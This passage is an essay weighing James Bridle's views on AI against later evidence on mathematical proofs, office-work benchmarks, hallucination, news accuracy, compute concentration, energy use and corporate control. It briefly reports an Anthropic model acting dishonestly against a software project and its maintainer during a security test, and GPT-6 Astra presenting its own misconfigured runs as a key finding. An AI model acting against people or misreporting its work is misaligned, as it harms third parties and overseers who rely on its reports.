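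A better objection is that a proof should explain why something is true. Alpöge tried to write a version for human readers. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but cannot yet explain why in a form a person could follow. This leaves some room for Bridle's doubt about whether the machines' output is meaningful, but none for the idea that they are bad at mathematics.

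The Navier–Stokes result also revived the argument about appropriation. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been applying smooth forcing to the Euler equations before OpenAI began, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Nobody has shown that the drafts made any difference, but users can have as much reason to worry about appropriation when a model is very capable as when it is poor.

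### Office work and freelance projects

The same companies' models do much worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests them on its own staff's tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and marks the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of these requirements on average. They counted this as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones.

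A month later, Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the staff standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, so the result slightly understates what the models can do.

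The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work, including architecture, 3D design, video and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on a real freelance project with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release did as well as the professional on 2.5 percent of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent.

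A model can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and then produce a cluttered chart, as Fable 5.1 did for Epoch. Part of the reason is probably that a computer can immediately check whether a step in a proof is valid, so a model can make a vast number of attempts and keep what works. No program can check as reliably whether a chart is clear or a chair is comfortable. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern in their test, where models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement.

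### Consciousness

None of this is very relevant to whether a chatbot has experiences, because a machine might prove theorems without feeling anything, and a mouse can presumably feel pain even though it can't prove theorems.

In the Bijutsu-Techo interview, Bridle asked whether AI is alive and said they didn't know and were thinking about it. But Bridle believes that everything is alive, including mountains, so being alive would not distinguish a chatbot from a desk.

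Researchers who want a narrower answer have started from scientific theories of consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed features that leading theories connect with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system. They compared AI systems of the time with the list and found no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny.

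Asking a chatbot whether it is conscious doesn't help much, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. The claim that chatbots are unconscious is therefore plausible but unproven. Bridle's warning about search engines and classrooms doesn't depend on that claim, since an encyclopedia can be trustworthy without being conscious.

### Why models hallucinate, and how often

Later evidence supports Bridle most strongly on facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explained mathematically why false answers arise and why they persist. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it cannot work out a person's birthday from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory implies that a model that has completed only the first stage of training will give false answers for at least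 about a fifth of those birthdays. The theory is based on the idea that a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones cannot reliably produce only true ones.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and a blank earns zero, so it always pays to guess. Developers compete on these tests, and so they end up building good guessers. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then pays only when

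$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t.$$

With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model scores higher on average if it answers only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

Chatbots are usually scored by how many questions they answer correctly, which can be misleading. In OpenAI's own results on a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini would rank above the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, because it answered 24 percent correctly and the newer model answered 22 percent. But o4-mini answered 75 percent wrongly, compared with only 26 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer the other 52 percent.

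This explanation fits badly with what Bridle told Bijutsu-Techo, that people criticise AI hallucinations as errors or lies "when really that's just how they understand the world". In 2023 Bridle had called it dangerous to believe that this kind of AI was knowledgeable or meaningful, but a year and a half later they credited it with an understanding of its own. The two statements are partly compatible, since something could understand the world in a strange way and still be a terrible source for a school essay. The 2023 warning was still the better account. A birthday is right or wrong whatever kind of mind produces it, and if Kalai and colleagues are right, many hallucinations come from guessing under exam conditions, which people do too.

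In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest study of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Twenty percent had major accuracy problems, including outdated information, and some answers still named Francis as pope after his death. Thirty-one percent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers.

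The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome because assistants compete with them for readers. They tested free versions that the companies have since replaced, and the BBC's own results were better than in a smaller test it had published that February, in which 51 percent of answers had significant problems. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the error rate in December 2026.

The sourcing errors are still the closest thing to a test of Bridle's forecast that people would no longer be able to tell hallucinations from sources. The journalists could spot the errors because they had the original reports and knew the subject. A reader who gets a wrong attribution, or none, doesn't have the easiest way to check the answer.

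Newer models can make mistakes that are harder to notice. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The finding was wrong even though the failures were real, and a reader would have had to look at the set-up to notice.

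### Whether critics should call it stupid

The linguist Emily Bender would drop the word "intelligence". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, and Bender says it was a marketing term even then. It now covers chess programs, translation, face matching, protein prediction and chatbots. Bender argues that giving these separate systems one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. She also argues that definitions of the term rely on human intelligence, which is itself poorly defined.

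Bender also uses ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, to show that conversation is weak evidence of thought. ELIZA followed simple rules, so if a user typed that ELIZA hated them, it swapped the pronouns and asked what made them think so. Bender argues that a large language model likewise reproduces patterns in the forms of words, that people read reasoning into the result, and that companies then claim general abilities based on a limited set of tests.

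The history and the warning about conversation are persuasive, but the claim that these are all purpose-built systems is less convincing now. Epoch tested the same models on coding, graphic design and research planning, and although they fell short of a professional standard, a single program attempted all three. The complaint about tests also doesn't apply to the proofs of 2026, which came after Bender finished the article, because there was no existing answer to the Riemann hypothesis for a model to learn. Bender can still say that this isn't reasoning, but that is then a claim about how a system works internally, and it can no longer be used to predict what the system will fail to do.

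Bridle and Bender both object to the way companies exploit science fiction, but their objections to the term "artificial intelligence" are nearly opposite. Bridle, who told Bijutsu-Techo that they prefer "machine intelligence", objects that people define intelligence too narrowly, by what humans do.

In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (2025), Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar objects to how critics use famous AI errors, such as recommending glue to keep cheese on a pizza, advising people to eat a small rock every day, or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Sarkar argues that almost nobody asks these questions to learn the answer. Most people want something funny to share, and the joke depends on imagining a naive user who would believe the AI. Sarkar advises researchers not to present such answers alongside real failures or use them to justify research, because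 this can undermine concern about genuine risks. For example, people who laugh at the "strawberry" error may conclude that AI could never take their job.

Sarkar concedes that less obvious errors can mislead people who sincerely want to know something. Bridle wrote about those errors in 2023, so this criticism does not undermine the essay's main warning. It also does not apply to Bridle's chair, because Bridle wanted something to sit on and used the chair for that purpose.

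The programmer Danilo Campos argued more bluntly in December 2023 that critics who call AI useless lose all credibility with people who have found it useful themselves. The Guardian essay risks losing credibility with these readers more through its title than through its argument, and the risk has grown as the models have improved. A mathematician who has spent the autumn of 2026 working with Claude has good reason to skip an essay called "The stupidity of AI", but would then miss a warning about sources that still applies when they ask Claude about anything outside mathematics.

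## Corporate control and Bridle's alternatives

Since the essay, Bridle has said less about whether AI is stupid and more about who controls it. In *Interview with James Bridle* (2025), published by the Brussels arts centre Bozar, they told Vermeulen that they did not see the software itself as a threat, but worried that companies' use of it was giving more financial, political and social power to an ever-smaller number of people. According to the notes to Le Random's April 2026 podcast episode, *James Bridle—Questioning Machine Intelligence with Peter Bauman*, Bridle thinks AI is already causing "consolidation of power, environmental destruction, and a spreading ontological crisis".

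### Hidden workers at Amazon

Part of Bridle's case about power concerns human work that companies pass off as automation. Amazon's Just Walk Out system let shoppers leave with their groceries and billed them automatically. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* recounts a report by the news site the Information that more than 1,000 workers in India had trained the system and checked some of its sales by hand. An anonymous source told the site that every 1,000 transactions needed as many as 700 human reviews. Amazon disputed this, saying that far fewer people did the work, though it wouldn't give a number. It also said that human reviewers were common wherever an AI system had to be accurate.

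Bridle wrote in 2024 that Amazon systematically uses this "fake robot trick" to lower the value of labour and keeps the difference, and that this produced Jeff Bezos's fortune of about $205 billion. That explanation is too simple, because in 2023 Amazon made roughly two-thirds of its operating profit from renting out computing power, not from its shops and deliveries. Hiding workers may still help to hold down their pay, since customers who think a machine adds up the bill have no reason to ask what the workers earn.

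### Who owns the computers

Computing power is also where Bridle's claim about concentration is strongest. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch measures computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and its data don't cover every owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, less than that of any one of the top American owners.

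The companies that build the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Most of Anthropic's comes from Google and Amazon, two of its large investors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

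These developers also compete with one another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100s and Google DeepMind's at about 1.6 million, but the estimates are so uncertain that either could have been ahead. So no single company controls AI, and customers can switch chatbots. But competition for customers gives the public no say in what the companies build, and a start-up challenging them will probably have to rent computers from one of the same five owners.

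The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in an AI developer that uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial Stability* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Once chip makers and data-centre operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

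This debt spreads risk far more widely than control. A pension fund that buys the bonds can lose money if AI earns less than expected, but it gets no vote on what the company builds. The Bank also thinks borrowing on this scale may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, people who have never used a chatbot are helping to pay for it through their mortgages. Bridle could add both points to their case. But companies that depend on lenders can lose their power quickly if the lenders change their minds, and the Bank notes that investors' expectations of AI profits have swung repeatedly since July.

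### Open-weight models

The best evidence against Bridle's claim about control is the strength of open-weight models, because a company that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back from people who have downloaded them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months.

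The gap may be wider than such scores suggest. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026), a Vietnamese news story, reports that new tests by the company Artificial Analysis suggest Chinese open-weight models are weaker than previously estimated. Even so, a lag of some months is short for anyone who wants a good model that no company can switch off.

But most of the people who make these models also work for companies. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, most of the site's favourites come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and DeepSeek. Other people have built more than 170,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen. That is a lot of independent work, but it all depends on a model that Alibaba chose to train and release, and Alibaba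 could keep the next one private. Chinese rules also require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the government's aims shape these models alongside the owner's commercial ones, an influence that Bridle's idea of corporate AI largely leaves out.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't resolve Bridle's complaint about training data either. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. An illustrator can download such a model for free but can't find out whether it was trained on their drawings. The largest open-weight models also need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who use them rent machines in a data centre.

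### Electricity

Bridle told Vermeulen that the current way of building AI has "huge environmental costs". Their apparent size depends on whether one measures the industry's total electricity use or the electricity used to produce a single answer.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, from April 2025, estimated that all data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. It projected that this would more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI as the main cause. The global share is modest, but data centres are geographically concentrated, and in Ireland they already use more than a fifth of the electricity.

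According to Epoch's chip users explorer, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Running at full power all year, 1.9 gigawatts would use nearly 17 terawatt-hours, or 4 percent of the electricity all data centres used in 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years. Its electrical capacity grew between nine- and tenfold, because better chips cut the power needed for each unit of computing by a little over 40 percent.

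A single answer uses very little electricity. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a microwave oven uses in one second. The figure includes cooling and idle machines but leaves out training. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would need only about 10 megawatts of continuous power, which is half a percent of OpenAI's capacity. Most of the electricity must therefore go to other uses, such as training, research, video and agents that work for hours. A person who feels guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe can probably stop worrying, but the median prompt is no guide to how much electricity 10,000 agents use in 88 hours of work on a fluid dynamics problem.

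"Environmental destruction" is a strong phrase for an industry that uses this share of the world's electricity, much of it for things other than AI. The damage also depends on whether new data centres run on gas or on wind and solar power. But Bridle is right to look at the totals, which are rising quickly.

### The "ontological crisis"

Ontology is the study of what exists, so an ontological crisis would mean that people no longer know what is real. Le Random calls the same effect "Uncertainty" in the podcast's list of chapters. Bridle's answers to Vermeulen suggest two ways AI might contribute to it. Bridle called AI dangerous to how people understand the world because it now plays a part in reproducing news and academic knowledge. They also said that systems nobody understands determine people's lives and make them feel helpless, and that this helplessness comes out as fear and anger and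 has fuelled the rise of the far right.

The worry about news resembles the essay's warning about hallucinations, and philosophers would more often call it epistemic, or about knowledge. The worry about helplessness goes further, and better chatbots wouldn't remove it. Someone could always get correct answers from a machine they don't understand, owned by a company they can't influence, and feel more helpless than before. Bridle had made a similar argument about computers in general in *New Dark Age*.

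This is the hardest of Bridle's three effects to test. Far-right parties were gaining ground in much of Europe years before ChatGPT, and political scientists have many other explanations for their rise. Bridle sensibly doesn't blame AI alone, but that makes AI's share of the blame almost impossible to estimate.

### Whether AI is under its makers' control

In *AI is doing exactly what its creators want it to do*, El Mundo's interviewer asked whether AI had escaped its creator like a golem, the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. Bridle disagreed, saying that AI was doing what its creators wanted, "which is make money". Bridle added that the people who run technology companies like to pretend that they too are at the mercy of the systems, which makes everyone else feel powerless. Bridle said such people would do anything to stay dominant, "including inventing fantasies of Skynet",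 the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Anthropic each published an account of a security test that had gone wrong, in which one of Anthropic's models acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. But Anthropic had not wanted its model to behave this way and condemned the conduct as dishonest, so "exactly what its creators want" is a false description of that model.

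The best defence of Bridle's argument is that companies still chose to build and sell such systems. In this case, people also chose to run the test with the model connected to the internet and its safeguards against hacking switched off. They can't excuse themselves by saying they never wanted the model to do harm, especially if they knew it was hard to control and removed its restraints anyway. Bridle was also talking about AI as a business, which can make money for its owners even when a particular model does something they hate.

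This is a good argument about responsibility, but making it means dropping the claim about control, since the dog's owner is to blame because he couldn't control the dog. Bridle's comparison between corporations and AI also weakens that claim. In the same answer to El Mundo, Bridle said the point of the comparison was that people already live inside complex, opaque systems over which they have little control. If that is true of a financial market, it can easily be true of a very large neural network, and its owners may be telling the truth when they say they don't fully understand it.

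Bridle's suspicion about Skynet is partly justified, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. But the institute doesn't sell models, and neither does the Bank of England, which writes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents and to align them, meaning to get them to pursue what their developers intend. People can worry about both the machines and their owners, because if a few companies build systems they can't reliably control, a few people are deciding how much risk everyone else has to take.

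### A second chair

Bridle's alternatives to corporate AI are mostly small and practical. In *AI Chair 1.1* (2024), they tried to repeat their furniture design experiment without depending on ChatGPT. They first ran two small models, LLaVA 1.5 and Phi-2, on their own secondhand laptop, using a free program from Mozilla. This gave Bridle privacy and control, but the laptop produced only a few words a minute, and neither model could design a chair. The models mixed up the materials and handled measurements poorly, and Bridle described their own sketches of the results as very creative interpretations.

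So Bridle turned to the chatbot of Mistral, a French AI company. Its plan had the same 4-millimetre plywood seat as ChatGPT's, but no way to attach it to the legs. When Bridle pointed this out, the chatbot suggested adding blocks to the back legs, and Bridle added some to the front as well. The plan also included armrests, but it was unclear where they went. Only the thin seat joined the front of the chair to the back, so Bridle used the armrest pieces as braces. The seat cracked as soon as Bridle sat on it, and they had to put a beam underneath. The legs were 60 centimetres long, when a normal seat is about 45 centimetres off the ground, and even Bridle's feet didn't reach the floor. Bridle had expected this but didn't shorten the legs, so that they could compare the chair with later ones.

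Bridle thought Mistral less capable than ChatGPT with materials and human dimensions, but found its chair far more interesting. They especially liked the braces, which they said they would not have thought of if the instructions had not given them a problem to solve. This falls short of the odd but clever designs Bridle had hoped for in 2022, because the cleverness was Bridle's own. Other confusing instructions, such as a badly translated manual, might have prompted it just as well.

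The experiment shows what a user had to give up in April 2024 to be independent of large companies. The independence was also only partial, because Microsoft had made Phi-2. Small models have improved a great deal since, and a newer one could probably handle the chair task. But the 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-27B, which broke Hugging Face's record for how fast a model became popular, take up more than 13 gigabytes even when heavily compressed. Bridle's models were files of about one gigabyte, and they already pushed the laptop to its limit.

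### Goats, sheep and solar panels

When Vermeulen asked what AI should look like if it met today's needs, Bridle gave the example of researchers who attached sensors to goats and sheep in Italian earthquake zones. Bridle said that the animals became very excited before earthquakes, and that machine learning could detect this in the data and warn people without anyone needing to know how the animals sense an earthquake coming.

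There is little evidence that monitoring animals can predict earthquakes, though the idea is attractive because the software would extend people's senses through other creatures without disrupting the creatures' lives. In the best-known Italian study, from 2020, Martin Wikelski and colleagues put sensors on six cows, five sheep and two dogs at one farm, choosing animals that had reportedly behaved oddly before earlier earthquakes. They found unusual activity up to 20 hours before some tremors. A warning system also has to avoid false alarms, because people will not leave their homes every time the animals are restless, and the US Geological Survey says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. If the method did work, it would need only a small model, trained for this one job and unable to draft a letter or prove a theorem. A large language model without sensors couldn't detect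 the animals' unusual activity.

Community energy has even less to do with what chatbots are for. Bridle told Vermeulen that they had started building their own solar panels when they were depressed about the climate, and that it made them feel less uncertain. They were now trying to start an energy community, a group that builds, shares and learns to run its own renewable supply. For Bridle, such work answers the helplessness behind the ontological crisis because it lets people act meaningfully without understanding everything around them. It might well help those who take part, but an ordinary rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so matching OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would take more than 25 million of them.

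### Large models without large companies

None of these projects could replace a large general-purpose model, and Bridle doesn't say they should. Projects that Bridle doesn't mention come closest to replacing one. Mozilla reports that a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for its own language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. This directly addresses the complaint about enclosure, because the people who supplied the training data decide what happens to it. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national language model on public supercomputers and released the parameters, data and code.

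The Swiss model shows that a large language model can be built without a company, but keeping up with the companies is harder. Epoch reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva funded by more than 20 countries, has an annual budget of about 3 percent of that amount.

Governments could spend more, or they could let companies build large models and take more control over how the companies use them. Bridle told El Mundo that any technological problem becomes a political one at sufficient scale. The Le Random conversation also covered citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and recommend what to do. An assembly could recommend where a data centre may be built or whether schools should use a chatbot, but its recommendations would matter only if a government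 was willing to impose them on some of the richest companies in the world.
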